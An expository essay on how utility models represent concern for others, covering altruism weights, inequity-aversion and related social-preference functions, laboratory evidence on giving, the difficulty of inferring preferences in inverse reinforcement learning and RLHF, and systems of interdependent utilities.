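# Concern for others in models of human utility, and where one agent ends and another begins

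## Utility, welfare and the agent

People often have other-regarding preferences, which are preferences that depend on what happens to someone else. These can be kindly, hostile or concerned with fairness. Parents go without so that their children can have more, voters back taxes that they will have to pay themselves, and some people will accept a loss to see a rival lose more. Economists and decision theorists describe such preferences with a utility function, just as they do for a shopper choosing between apples and oranges. AI researchers have adopted utility functions to infer from people's behaviour what they want.

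A utility function fitted to a person's choices mixes that person's own interests with those of everyone they care about. Anyone who wants to know what is good for the person, or to add up the interests of many people, has to separate the two. The modeller also has to draw the agent boundary by deciding which choosers to treat as one decision-maker with one utility function. A couple with one bank account, for example, may be easier to describe as one decision-maker than as two.

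### Utility as a record of choices

In choice theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that outcomes a person prefers get higher numbers. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 900, 5 and 0. If there are finitely many outcomes, such a function exists as long as the person can compare any two of them (counting indifference as an answer) and the comparisons do not run in a circle.

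Theorists use gambles to give meaning to the gaps between utility numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person whose preferences over gambles obey a few further axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, but the relative sizes of the gaps are not.

In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) described how the theory of revealed preference defines utility without reference to motive. An observer sees you choose x when you could have had y, records that you prefer x, and defines your utility as a numerical representation of such preferences. You can then fail to maximise your own utility only by being inconsistent, for instance by taking x today and y tomorrow from the same pair. A miser and a saint can meet this consistency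 requirement equally well. The requirement has content because behaviour could violate it, but Sen thought it hard to test outside the laboratory, since people like variety and their tastes change between choices.

### Ann, Ben and the altruism weight

Suppose Ann can take a benefit worth 6 to herself or pass one worth 10 to Ben, and she passes it on.

Three quantities are in play. Ann's own value, written v(Ann), is how she ranks outcomes when she leaves their effects on other people out of account; the literature also uses the names egoistic utility, traditional value and intrinsic reward. Her overall utility, V, represents her choices with everything she cares about included, Ben among it. A simple way to connect the two is

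V = v(Ann) + λ·v(Ben),

where the altruism weight λ is how much a unit of Ben's own value counts for Ann relative to a unit of her own. Keeping the benefit gives V = 6 and passing it on gives V = 10λ, so she passes it on when λ exceeds 0.6. With a negative λ she would pay to make Ben worse off.

Ann's one choice is consistent with a λ of 0.61 or a λ of 3, but gambles can narrow the range. Suppose she can give up her certain 6 for a probability p that Ben gets his 10, with nothing for either of them otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 0.75, then 6 = 0.75 × 10λ, and λ is 0.8. This calculation assumes that the 6 and the 10 are known and measured on a common scale. If Ben's benefit had been recorded as 20 units of half the size, the same behaviour would have given a λ of 0.4.

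Welfare, the remaining quantity, is how well a person's life goes for that person, and it can differ from both v and V. A person can be wrong about their own welfare. The entry *Altruism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who immerses herself in philosophy because she finds the problems deep. She would think it strange to call this part of her own good, but her friends could be right to call it that. According to the entry, Aristotle held that acting generously is part of living well. If he was right, Ann's welfare may rise when she passes the benefit on, although by her own value she is 6 short of what she could have had. A hedonist would instead judge the effect on her welfare by how she felt afterwards.

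The weight λ is older than the rest of this formalism. Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) considers two people, X and Y, who bargain with each other and whose own utilities are P and Π. If they sympathise with each other, as Edgeworth thought people already did in domestic dealings, then in a calm moment X will tend to maximise P + λΠ, and Y will tend to maximise Π + μP. He called λ a coefficient of effective sympathy.

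He then worked out that sympathy shortens what he called the contract curve, the set of arrangements from which no change would suit both parties. Two pure egoists can settle at any point on their curve. Under the usual assumptions about curvature, each point on the curve maximises some weighted sum of P and Π. For egoists, the weight on Π relative to P can be anything from zero to infinity, but for sympathisers it has to lie between λ and 1/μ. When both coefficients are 0.5, that means between one half and two. When both are 1, the relative weight must also be 1, so the only point left is the utilitarian one, where total utility is greatest.

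The dictum that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest" comes from Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics*. Sen pointed out that Edgeworth did not believe this of people in general. Edgeworth thought the real nineteenth-century man was "for the most part an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian", and defended the assumption for war and trade, where he expected moral feeling to have little force. An appendix to the book describes a person who gives a neighbour's happiness a fraction of the weight of their own, and the fraction shrinks with social distance.

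In psychology, Jack Sawyer's 1966 altruism scale put cooperative, individualistic and competitive people on one continuum by how much they value another's welfare relative to their own. In the present notation, these are λ = 1, λ = 0 and λ = −1. The *Ring Measure of Social Values* page from the University of British Columbia's Sauder School describes a later questionnaire of 24 scenarios, which adds an altruistic orientation that maximises the other person's outcome. No finite λ represents this orientation exactly, because Ann's own term would have to vanish from the formula.

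### Other readings of the same act

Caring about Ben is only one explanation of what Ann did. She and Ben may act as a unit, choosing 10 over 6 regardless of who receives it. The arithmetic is then the same as for λ = 1, but neither of them is weighing the other's interests against their own. She may be following a rule, having promised Ben the next benefit that came along. (In the Stanford entry's example, returning a borrowed book on time is a moral act, while giving someone a book because they will enjoy it is an altruistic one.) She may have felt watched, and an onlooker's good opinion may be worth more than 6 to her, in which case λ could be zero. She may also have pressed the wrong button by mistake.

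These readings imply different choices when the circumstances change. If Ben's benefit falls from 10 to 7, an Ann with λ = 0.8 now keeps hers, because 5.6 is less than 6. The unit still passes it on, because 7 is more than 6. The promise-keeper passes it on at 7 and probably at 2. The watched Ann passes it on until the onlooker leaves the room. The readings also differ in what would count as helping Ann. A friend who knew that she cared about Ben would leave the benefit with him, but one who knew that she had pressed the wrong button would try to get it back.

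People can also act from mixed motives. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's cases, a driver slows down near playing children partly for their sake and partly to avoid prosecution. Her caution is both altruistic and self-interested, and an observer can't tell from her speed how much each motive contributes.

### Is all action selfish?

An old argument would make the list above pointless: everyone maximises their own utility, including Ann, who would otherwise have kept the benefit, so she acted selfishly, as everyone does.

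The first premise is true of anyone whose choices are consistent, because of how the theory defines utility. A person's "own" utility function is the one that describes their choices, and it can count other people's good as well as theirs. Ann's V contains a term for Ben, and she gives that term its weight by maximising V. If we call this selfish, no consistent person can be unselfish, and the word no longer distinguishes Ann from someone who would have let Ben go without. Sen called this move "definitional egoism" and noted that Joseph Butler was already preaching against it in the 1720s.

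A more serious claim is psychological egoism, the doctrine that people help others only as a means to some good of their own. The usual armchair argument for it assumes that every action has a desire behind it and that all desires work like hunger. On this view, Ann wants Ben to have the benefit only to get a glow from it, just as a hungry person wants food to feel full.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects both premises. If "desire" means whatever state moves a person to act, the first is a tautology. The second fails for a parent who sets money aside so that her children will prosper long after her death. She wants them to prosper, though she will not be there to enjoy it and cannot be confident now that her plan will work.

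That refutes the armchair argument but leaves open the empirical question of whether some self-interested motive accompanies every kind act. Perhaps one does, since people do not see all of their own motives. According to the entry, this weaker claim is hard to refute, but it is about as hard to refute the claim that some concern for others accompanies everything people do for themselves. It seems sensible to treat the degree of altruism as varying from person to person and to settle it by evidence, which is what writing λ as an unknown number amounts to.

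The mistake of inferring self-interest from choice is less obvious, and more harmful, when someone takes V as a measure of Ann's welfare. For Sen, a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which personal welfare may be only one. He also thought it a mistake to treat choices as the only evidence, since one could also ask Ann.

### Who chooses, who matters, who counts

Talk of where one agent ends and another begins tends to run together questions that have different answers.

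The question of where one agent ends and another begins can be split into three. The first is who chooses. A married couple, a committee or a firm may coordinate its decisions so well that a single utility function predicts them. The second is whose outcomes matter to the chooser. Ben's outcomes matter to Ann, but this does not make Ben part of Ann. Sen observed that families, friends, local communities and classes lie between the self and everyone. A person can care about any of these groups without making decisions jointly with them. The third is who counts separately when somebody adds up how well everyone is doing.

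A baby chooses almost nothing, but it matters greatly to its parents and has claims of its own. Many people would deny that a company, which makes many choices, has any welfare apart from that of its owners, staff and customers. If Ann and Ben both set λ = 1, they rank every outcome identically, so it may be reasonable to treat them as two parts of one agent when asking who chooses. That is no reason to count them as one person when food is short, because each of them gets hungry separately.

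*Mathematical Psychics* already considered both individuals and groups as units. Edgeworth asked how to distribute resources for the greatest total happiness, and he allowed that the unit receiving a share is often a group, such as a married couple with a common household. He saw a difficulty in this, because the groups most capable of happiness may include individuals who are not the most capable of it on their own.

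λ does not determine how much a claimant counts. In an earlier book of 1877, Edgeworth weighted each being's pleasure by its capacity for pleasure, which he tied to its place in evolution, and denied that a then famous gorilla, Mr. Pongo, "was to count for one". Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, shows that Edgeworth applied the same reasoning to human races, sexes and classes, and argues that the scheme presented existing hierarchies as science. Whoever computes the total sets this kind of weight, whereas Ann's λ is a fact about Ann. Including her λ in the total may count Ben's benefit twice, once through him and again through her.

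### Learning what people want from what they do

These questions also arise when AI researchers try to infer preferences from data. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program searches for a reward function that would make a person's observed behaviour approximately optimal. A reward function gives a score to each situation and action, and researchers assume that the person is trying to maximise the total score over time.

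In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs. Researchers fit a reward function that gives the preferred outputs higher scores, then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well.

Both methods allow for error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common assumption, Boltzmann rationality, under which a person makes choice c with probability proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]). E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are random at β = 0 and approach perfect maximisation as β grows.

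How much we can infer from Ann's act depends on β. At β = 0.5, she would mistakenly pass the benefit on about 5 per cent of the time if λ = 0, and would pass it on about 73 per cent of the time if λ = 0.8. Seeing her do it once therefore favours λ = 0.8 over λ = 0 by roughly 15 to 1. At β = 0.1 the figures are 35 and 55 per cent, so the same observation is only weak evidence that she cares.

In their standard forms, both methods fit one reward function to one chooser. When the ratings come from many people, developers commonly pool them and fit a single function, as if one person had given them all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this overlooks how far people's values differ and conflict. They also call preference a "thin" concept, meaning that it ranks one option above another but leaves out the reasons.

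A program that learned from Ann's choices would correctly score passing above keeping, and it could predict her next choice well. It would have estimated V. If it mistook this estimate for v, it would infer that Ann would rather not have the benefit worth 6 to her. More choices of the same kind would only make it more confident, because they may not distinguish her own interests from her concern for Ben.

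## Caring about what others receive

The formula V = v(Ann) + λ·v(Ben) gives Ben the same weight, λ, whether he is rich or destitute and whether Ann is ahead of him or behind. People in laboratory experiments do not behave as if the weight were constant. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. In an ultimatum game, the second player, the responder, can reject the proposed division, and then neither gets anything. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025) reviews some three decades of such games, which strangers typically play once and anonymously, so that nobody can profit from a good reputation. It reports that dictators give away about 20 per cent of the money on average, which points to a positive λ, but that many responders reject uneven offers even though they lose money by it. Because the proposer loses more than they do,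 these rejections point to a negative λ.

Economists fit both facts with one function by letting the weight depend on how much each player has. The functions below take only material payoffs as inputs. The chooser receives x and the other player receives y, so own value is x.

### Five functions

The linear function is V = x + λy. Here λ is a price, the most Ann would give up for Ben to receive one more unit. With λ = 0.3, she would pay up to 30 cents for him to receive a dollar. In the other functions this price changes with the division of money, so it is a convenient way to compare them. A linear altruist has no taste for equality. When she divides a fixed sum, she keeps all of it if λ is below 1 and gives all of it away if λ is above 1.

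Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, used a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), a form that economists also apply to ordinary goods:

V = [a·x^ρ + (1 − a)·y^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The share parameter a measures selfishness. The exponent ρ, which is at most 1, governs how easily one person's gain makes up for the other's loss. At ρ = 1 the function is linear, with λ = (1 − a)/a. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches min(x, y), the utility of someone who cares only about whoever has less. The amount Ann would give up for Ben's next unit is ((1 − a)/a)·(x/y)^(1−ρ), so for ρ below 1 it falls as Ben gets richer. With a = 2/3 and ρ close to 0, she would give up about 1 unit if she has twice as much as he does, and about 0.25 if she has half as much. This amount is never negative, so nobody with these preferences would give up anything to make someone else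 poorer.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's inequity aversion, from 1999, does allow for that. For two players, as Fehr and Charness set it out, the function is

V = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0).

The envy parameter α is the utility the chooser loses for each unit by which she is behind, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, is the utility she loses for each unit by which she is ahead. In larger groups, both terms average the gaps over all the other players. Ann values Ben's next unit at β/(1 − β) of her own units when she is ahead and −α/(1 + α) when she is behind. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, she would pay up to 67 cents to give him a dollar when ahead and up to 50 cents to take a dollar from him when behind. The function rules out costly gifts from anyone who is already behind. Because it consists of straight lines, it also rules out small gifts in a dictator game. The dictator keeps everything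 if β is below one half and gives away exactly half if β is above it.

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels proposed a similar function in 2000, V = f(x, σ), where σ is the chooser's share of everything the players receive. For a given x, utility is highest when σ is 1/n, an equal share among n players. With two players, this works much like Fehr and Schmidt's function, except that f can be curved and so can account for small gifts. With three, the two functions can rank outcomes differently. Suppose Ann will get 5 and can choose whether Ben and Carol get 5 each or 9 and 1. Her share is a third either way, so she is indifferent under Bolton and Ockenfels's function, but under Fehr and Schmidt's she prefers the equal division.

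Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin left envy out and built their function of 2002 from a concern for the total and for whoever is worst off:

V = (1 − γ)x + γ[δ·min(x, y) + (1 − δ)(x + y)].

Here γ is the weight on social welfare relative to the chooser's own payoff, and δ is the share of that welfare that depends on the worst-off player. (The model also has a term for responding to bad treatment, which belongs with reciprocity.) For Ben to get one more dollar, Ann would give up as much as γ(1 − δ) dollars when she has less than he does and γ/(1 − γδ) dollars when she has more. With both parameters at 0.5, that is 25 cents and 67 cents. So Ann cares more about Ben when he has less than she does, but she never wants him to lose money.

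They had evidence for leaving envy out. In one of their tasks, 69 per cent of the students chose 400 for themselves and 750 for someone else over 400 each. In another, half chose 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person over 400 each, giving up $1 for every $14 a stranger gained, even though it left them with less than the stranger. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel reached a similar conclusion with about 380 students of economics and business. According to Fehr and Charness, later work found that non-economists put substantially more weight on equality than economists do, so Engelmann and Strobel's choice of students may have determined their result.

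The functions disagree about Ann's original choice between keeping her 6 and passing 10 to Ben.

| Function | Ann passes the benefit on when | Would she pay to lower Ben's payoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | λ > 0.6 | Only if λ < 0 |
| CES, with ρ above 0 | (1 − a)/a > 0.6^ρ | No |
| Fehr–Schmidt | Never | Yes, if she is behind |
| Bolton–Ockenfels, as x + f(σ) | f(0) − f(1) > 6 | Possibly, if she is behind |
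| Charness–Rabin | γ(10 − 4δ) > 6 | No |

If Ann has Fehr–Schmidt preferences, her utility is 6(1 − β) from keeping the benefit, which is positive, and −10α from passing it on, which is not, so she keeps it. She would rather not be ahead of Ben, but passing the benefit on would leave her with nothing and put her further behind him than keeping it would put her ahead. Her choice also depends on what she counts as a payoff. If she already had 20 more than Ben and counted it, she would be choosing between 26 for herself with 0 for Ben and 20 for herself with 10 for Ben, and she would pass the benefit on whenever β exceeded 0.375. Experimenters usually assume that players compare only the money in the game, which is reasonable for strangers who know nothing about each other but much less so for friends.

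### An ultimatum game over 10

Suppose a proposer offers a responder s out of 10, where s is less than 5. If the responder accepts, she is behind by 10 − 2s, and her Fehr–Schmidt utility is s − α(10 − 2s). If she rejects, both players get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore rejects when

s < 10α/(1 + 2α).

With α = 1, the threshold is 3.33. She rejects an offer of 3, which is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to her, and accepts an offer of 4, which is worth 4 − 2 = 2. The threshold is 2.5 at α = 0.5 and approaches 5 as α grows, so no amount of envy makes her reject an equal split. β doesn't affect the threshold, because she is never ahead.

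A linear altruist gets s + λ(10 − s) from accepting. If λ is positive, this sum is positive for every offer, so she accepts even an offer of zero because she values the proposer's 10. CES and Charness–Rabin responders also accept every positive offer, because their utility never falls when either player's payoff rises. With positive weights on the other player, these three functions therefore cannot describe a responder who turns down 3, unless she made a mistake or was angry with the proposer for reasons that the payoffs leave out.

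Her refusal is weak evidence for inequity aversion, because a spiteful responder with a linear λ of −0.5 has the same threshold, 3.33. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to observe them when they are ahead, for example as dictators. A spiteful dictator will give nothing, whereas a Fehr–Schmidt dictator with β above one half will share equally.

Inequity-averse people can also behave like selfish ones. Fehr and Charness describe a market version in which two responders face one proposer and a lottery picks the winner if both accept. Suppose the offer is 0.3 out of 10, α is 1 for both responders, and one of them expects the other to accept. If she rejects, she gets 0 while the others get 9.7 and 0.3, and her utility is −(9.7 + 0.3)/2 = −5. If she accepts and wins, her utility is 0.3 − 9.4/2 − 0.15β, which is at worst −4.55. So she accepts an offer that she would have rejected if she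 had faced the proposer alone, because rejecting it no longer reduces the proposer's share. Experiments with competing responders find far fewer rejections and far more unequal offers.

### Does giving obey the axioms?

Fitting any of these functions makes sense only if people give consistently enough for some function to fit. To test whether they do, Andreoni and Miller treated giving as a purchase and varied its price. Each of their 176 volunteers from economics courses made eight decisions (eleven in the last session) about how to divide tokens with an anonymous partner. The value of a token to each person varied between decisions. For example, it might be worth 3 points to the volunteer and 1 to the partner, or the other way round. Giving the partner one point therefore cost the volunteer between a quarter of a point and 4 points. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters carried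 out one randomly chosen decision.

They checked whether the choices satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Revealed preferences can form a chain linking two divisions that were never directly compared. If a chain of one or more links shows that a person prefers division A to division B, choosing B when A was available with tokens left over violates GARP. Suppose someone passes all 40 tokens when each is worth 3 points to her and 1 to her partner, but keeps all 40 when each is worth 1 point to her and 3 to him. In the first decision she chooses 0 points for herself and 40 for him, although she could have had 40 for herself with tokens left over. In the second she chooses 40 for herself and 0 for him, although she could have given him 40 with tokens left over. No utility function that rises with both payoffs can produce this pair of choices. For choices from budgets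 like these, a well-behaved utility function that could have generated them exists if and only if they satisfy GARP.

Eighteen of the 176 subjects broke GARP or one of two stricter axioms, most so narrowly that a tiny change in one choice would have removed the violation. Only three, or 1.7 per cent, had violations that would remain after a 5 per cent cut in their budgets. When Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 subjects who chose at random, 78 per cent broke the axioms with eight budgets and 95 per cent with eleven. The test was therefore fairly demanding, although a person who always keeps everything passes it automatically.

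About 23 per cent of the subjects kept every token. Another 14 per cent always equalised the payoffs, as min(x, y) implies, and 6 per cent gave each token to whoever it was worth more to, as if maximising x + y. Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest of these patterns, which brought the totals to 47, 30 and 22 per cent. For each pattern, they then fitted a CES function to the subjects who followed it only approximately. The estimates imply that, when payoffs are equal, the nearly selfish would pay 32 cents to give their partner a dollar, the near-equalisers 53 cents and the near-maximisers of the total 74 cents.

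In the last session, 34 subjects also made a different kind of decision. The experimenters fixed the division of tokens, for example 10 for the subject and 130 for the partner, and the subject chose how much each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Lowering the value reduced both players' payoffs, but it reduced the partner's more and so narrowed the gap. For example, a subject who chose 6 cents instead of 10 would get $0.60 instead of $1, and the partner would get $7.80 instead of $13. Eight subjects lowered the value at least once, mostly when they were behind. The CES function, which worked well elsewhere, cannot explain this behaviour at any parameter values, because under it a gain for the partner never lowers the subject's utility. Some convex preference could still explain the choices of four of the eight.

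Consistent choices reveal little about motive, as Sen's miser and saint showed, but they do mean that economists can analyse generosity to strangers with the same tools they use for the demand for groceries.

### How common each type is

Economics students are not representative of people in general, and this matters for research on concern for others. Much of the newer evidence comes from the Equality Equivalence Test, published by Rudolf Kerschbamer in 2015. Subjects choose repeatedly between an equal and an unequal division of payoffs between themselves and another person. The unequal division puts them ahead of the other person in one list of choices and behind in another, and its cost to them changes from line to line. The experimenter uses the points at which a subject switches between the divisions to infer whether she values the other person's payoff positively or negatively in each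 position. Altruists value it positively, or at least not negatively, in both positions, while inequality-averse subjects value it positively when ahead and negatively when behind.

Fehr and Charness collected results from five student samples in Austria, Germany and Poland, and from four broad population samples in Denmark, Germany and the United States.

| Type | Student samples | Broad samples |
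|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |
| Inequality-averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Envious or spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% |

Laboratory studies of students thus overstate selfishness and, oddly, altruism, and understate inequality aversion. Estimates from the broad samples vary widely, and some of the variation seems to come from the method. In one Danish sample, the test classed 47 per cent as altruistic and 23 per cent as inequality-averse. In a larger Danish sample, an algorithm that sorts people into clusters without fixing the types beforehand put 30 per cent in an altruistic cluster, 37 per cent in an inequality-averse one and 32 per cent in a mostly selfish one. Two Swiss samples yielded the same three clusters, with 46 and 51 per cent inequality-averse and 24 and 15 per cent mostly selfish. Fehr and Charness conclude that a large majority of people have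 social preferences of some kind. That holds in all of the broad samples, but it is less certain which kind is most common.

The number of people who appear selfish in an experiment also depends on how much they must give up to help others. In *The many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) gave Swiss university students 117 choices between two divisions of money, many of which let them help or harm another player at very little cost. They fitted a model in which the weight a person puts on the other's payoff can differ depending on whether that person is ahead or behind, with extra terms for reciprocity. They inferred the types of people from the data, and found three among the 160 students whose choices were consistent enough to analyse.

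About 40 per cent were strong altruists, who would pay 86 cents to give the other player a dollar when ahead and 19 cents when behind. Around half were moderate altruists, who would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. The remaining 10 per cent or so would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone who was ahead of them, and otherwise behaved selfishly. No purely selfish type appeared, and simulations by Bruhin and colleagues indicate that their method would have found one if it existed.

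This is more compatible with Andreoni and Miller's 23 per cent than it looks. Most of their subjects never had the chance to give someone else a point by giving up less than a third of a point, and none could do it for less than a quarter. A moderate altruist willing to give up at most 15 cents for someone else to receive a dollar would have kept every token and been classed as perfectly selfish.

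A single average weight would also have misled. The average student in the Swiss data would pay about 33 cents to help the other player when ahead and 10 cents when behind, and so should never harm anyone except by accident, but in some choices up to 20 per cent of the students reduced the other player's payoff. Such a minority can change the outcome of an ultimatum game, because even a selfish proposer has reason to make a decent offer if a few responders would reject a poor one.

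Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, tried to separate altruism from dislike of inequality within each person. In their main experiment, 73 undergraduates took turns choosing between two randomly drawn divisions and predicting one another's choices. Payoffs ran from 1 to 5 points, giving 625 possible pairs of divisions. The study compared 476 utility functions and favoured one with separate weights for one's own payoff, the other's payoff (altruism), envy and guilt, and an exponent on all the payoffs and the gaps between them. On average, participants weighted their own payoff about three times as heavily as the other's. About 27 per cent had a negative altruism weight.

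I would be misread if that 27 per cent passed for a head count of sadists.

Stanley and colleagues fitted the function to participants' predictions of what other people would choose. The participants earned course credit but no money, and they had eight seconds for each response. About 16 per cent had a negative fitted weight on their own payoff, which may reflect low stakes and haste more than self-sacrifice.

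If the exponent is 1, altruism and attitudes to inequality are indistinguishable in two-person choices. Someone with V = x + 0.3y behaves like someone who puts a weight of 1.3 on her own payoff and none on the other's, loses 0.3 for every unit by which she is ahead, and gains 0.3 for every unit by which she is behind, because both formulas reduce to x + 0.3y. Separating the two motives therefore depends on the exponent's curvature, and an error in the curvature would shift people between the categories.

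### Are the parameters traits?

If α, β or λ were a trait like height, it would be the same next month and in a different game. The evidence for stability over time is fairly good. Bruhin and colleagues had participants repeat their choices after three months and estimated much the same weights for the three types. In the German panel that Fehr and Charness cite, 65 per cent of people were inequality-averse in 2016 and 68 per cent in 2018, though the shares could stay stable even if individuals switched groups.

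The estimates vary more across games. Fehr and Charness report a meta-analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi of 297 estimates from 41 articles. In Fehr and Schmidt's notation, the average weight on envy, α, is 0.27 in dictator experiments and 0.73 in strategic games, where players may see each other as opponents, while β falls from 0.39 to 0.21. In the ultimatum formula, the first α implies rejecting offers below 1.7 out of 10, and the second implies rejecting those below 3.0. Different studies had different participants, so the gap does not measure how much any one person changes, but it does mean that a weight from one kind of game is a poor guide to the size of the weight in another.

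The ordering of people seems to hold up better across games. Bruhin and colleagues used their three types to predict how the same students would behave in ten trust games, where a player decides whether to repay a partner's trust, and in two games of reward and punishment. The types predicted behaviour much better than demographic and personality measures alone, and almost as well as a separate set of parameters for each student. Strong altruists rewarded fair treatment more than moderate ones did, and the students who hated being behind punished more. These students also repaid trust when it was not too expensive, though their estimated weights implied they never would.

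How people divide money also depends on who has a claim to it, which none of the five functions includes. Dictators keep more when they have earned the sum or won their role in a quiz. In an experiment with Austrian army recruits, pairs earned a joint reward and one member divided it. When the better performer had contributed 62.5 per cent, better performers who divided the reward took 54.5 per cent on average and weaker performers who did so took 42.7 per cent, both between an equal split and a proportional one. An economist who fitted α and β to these choices without knowing who had done the work would mistake views about what each person deserved for a degree of envy or generosity.

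It seems best, then, to treat a fitted weight as describing a person in a particular kind of situation and towards a particular kind of recipient. Even a strong altruist, the most generous of the three types in the Swiss experiment, would have kept the benefit rather than pass it to a stranger. The strong altruist's prices of 86 and 19 cents correspond to V = 0.54x + 0.46y when ahead and V = 0.84x + 0.16y when behind, so keeping the benefit gives 0.54 × 6 = 3.2 and passing it on gives 0.16 × 10 = 1.6. If Ann knew what she was doing when she passed it to Ben, either he means more to her than an anonymous partner would, or she cares about something besides the payoffs.

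## Utilities that depend on other people's utilities

All five functions in the previous section depend on what Ben receives, regardless of how he values it. Economists call this paternalistic altruism. A paternalistic Ann gives Ben a salad because salad is good for him, though he would rather have cake. A non-paternalistic Ann uses Ben's own valuation, in one of two ways. She can care about his own value, v, in which case she gives him the cake. Or she can care about his overall utility, V, which covers everything that matters to him, including Ann. Suppose Ben likes cake but would like it even better if Ann ate this slice. Giving it to him would raise his v and lower his V, so an Ann who cares about his V should eat it herself.

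*Games with Synergistic Preferences* (Jamison, 2011) argues for using V. If Ann is glad because Ben is happy, it should not matter to her whether cake or kindness made him happy. (Jamison allows an exception for firms, which probably care about each other's profits and not about the feelings that profits cause.) The problem is that Ben's V depends on Ann's, which depends on Ben's, and so on without end.

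### Solving the loop

Write 1 for Ann and 2 for Ben, and let a and b be the weights they put on each other's overall utility:

V1 = v1 + aV2
V2 = v2 + bV1.

Suppose a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, and Ann gives Ben the benefit worth 10. Ben's 10 is worth 8 to Ann. Her 8 is worth 4 to Ben, which takes him to 14. His extra 4 is worth 3.2 to her, which takes her to 11.2. The gains continue in this way, each 0.4 times the same person's previous one, and add up to 13.3 for Ann and 16.7 for Ben.

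Algebra gives the same answer without the rounds. Putting the second equation into the first gives V1 = v1 + av2 + abV1, and collecting the V1 terms gives

V1 = (v1 + a·v2)/(1 − ab).

Similarly, V2 = (v2 + b·v1)/(1 − ab). Economists call such a solution a fixed point because substituting these utilities into the equations returns the same utilities.

The loop multiplies v1 and v2 by the same factor, so it doesn't change their relative weights. Ann's λ, her weight on Ben's own value, is a, so she still passes the benefit on whenever a is above 0.6, whether Ben cares about her a lot or not at all. Keeping the benefit would have given her 6/0.6 = 10, which is less than 8/0.6 = 13.3, just as 6 is less than 8.

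The first term on the right has to be Ann's own value, not her utility. Jamison points out that if her V were an average of itself and Ben's V, it would have to equal Ben's V no matter what she got.

Jamison also finds that an altruist has more reason to be kind to an egoist than to another altruist, which seems to contradict the result that Ben's feelings make no difference. Jamison uses a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each player gets 0 if both cooperate and −6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −9. Jamison's altruist gives a weight of one half each to her own payoff and her opponent's utility. If her opponent is an egoist who defects, her utility is −3 if she cooperates and −6 if she defects. If the opponent is another altruist who defects, her utility is −5 if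 she cooperates and −6 if she defects, so she gains less by cooperating. According to Jamison, defection hurts an altruist less because the other player's gain consoles him.

But this altruist puts only half as much weight on his own payoff as the egoist does, because Jamison makes the two weights add up to one. If everyone's own payoff has a weight of 1, as in the equations above, an altruist with a given value of a ranks the outcomes identically against either opponent. The finding therefore depends on whether people who love others feel their own gains and losses less. Jamison chose the weights to keep utilities comparable in size with payoffs, so this choice is not evidence that they do.

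### When the loop explodes

If ab = 1, the equations usually have no solution. For example, Ann's utility cannot be 1 more than Ben's while his is 1 more than hers. If ab is greater than 1, there is a solution, but a bizarre one. With a = b = 2, it is

V1 = −(v1 + 2·v2)/3.

Ann likes her own benefits and loves Ben, yet in the algebraic solution her overall utility falls whenever either of them gets something good. If v1 and v2 are both 1, the two utilities go from 1 to 3, then 7, then 15 in successive rounds, and never settle. Setting both utilities to −1 solves the equations, but no sequence of reactions to good news would bring Ann and Ben there.

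Jamison avoids this by defining utility as the limit of the rounds. Any such limit solves the equations, but a solution need not be a limit. Other economists keep the equations and impose a condition called coherence. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, require that utilities beyond some size shrink in the next round, which rules out explosions, and that the system have exactly one solution. The second requirement excludes, for instance, a couple in which each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Their utilities could both be 0 or both be 1, so the same circumstances could leave both people happy or both unhappy.

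For two people with constant positive weights a and b, the utilities are coherent if and only if ab < 1. Ann can therefore give Ben's utility three times the weight of her own value, as long as b, the weight Ben gives to Ann's utility, is below one third.

In a larger group, the weights form a matrix A. Row i contains the weights that person i puts on everyone else's utility, with a zero in i's own place. The equations become V = v + AV, or (I − A)V = v, where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, showed how to study well-behaved systems of this kind with the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. A matrix has a dominant diagonal if the diagonal entry in each row is larger than all the other entries in that row put together, ignoring their signs. (Economists also allow a change in the units of each person's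 utility first.) The diagonal of I − A consists of ones, so it is enough that nobody's weights on other people add up to 1 or more. The solution is then

V = v + Av + A²v + A³v + …

where Av is people's concern for each other's own value, A²v is their concern for that concern, and the terms shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

The weights have to be checked for the whole group, not just for each pair. Suppose each of three friends puts a weight of 0.4 on each of the other two. Each friend's weights total 0.8, and if all three receive 1 unit of own value, each ends up with a utility of 5. With weights of 0.6, the total is 1.2 and the utilities grow without limit, although any two of the friends alone would have finite utilities, since 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36, which is less than 1. Bergstrom extended the theory to infinitely many people, which economists need when each generation cares about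 the next and there is no last generation.

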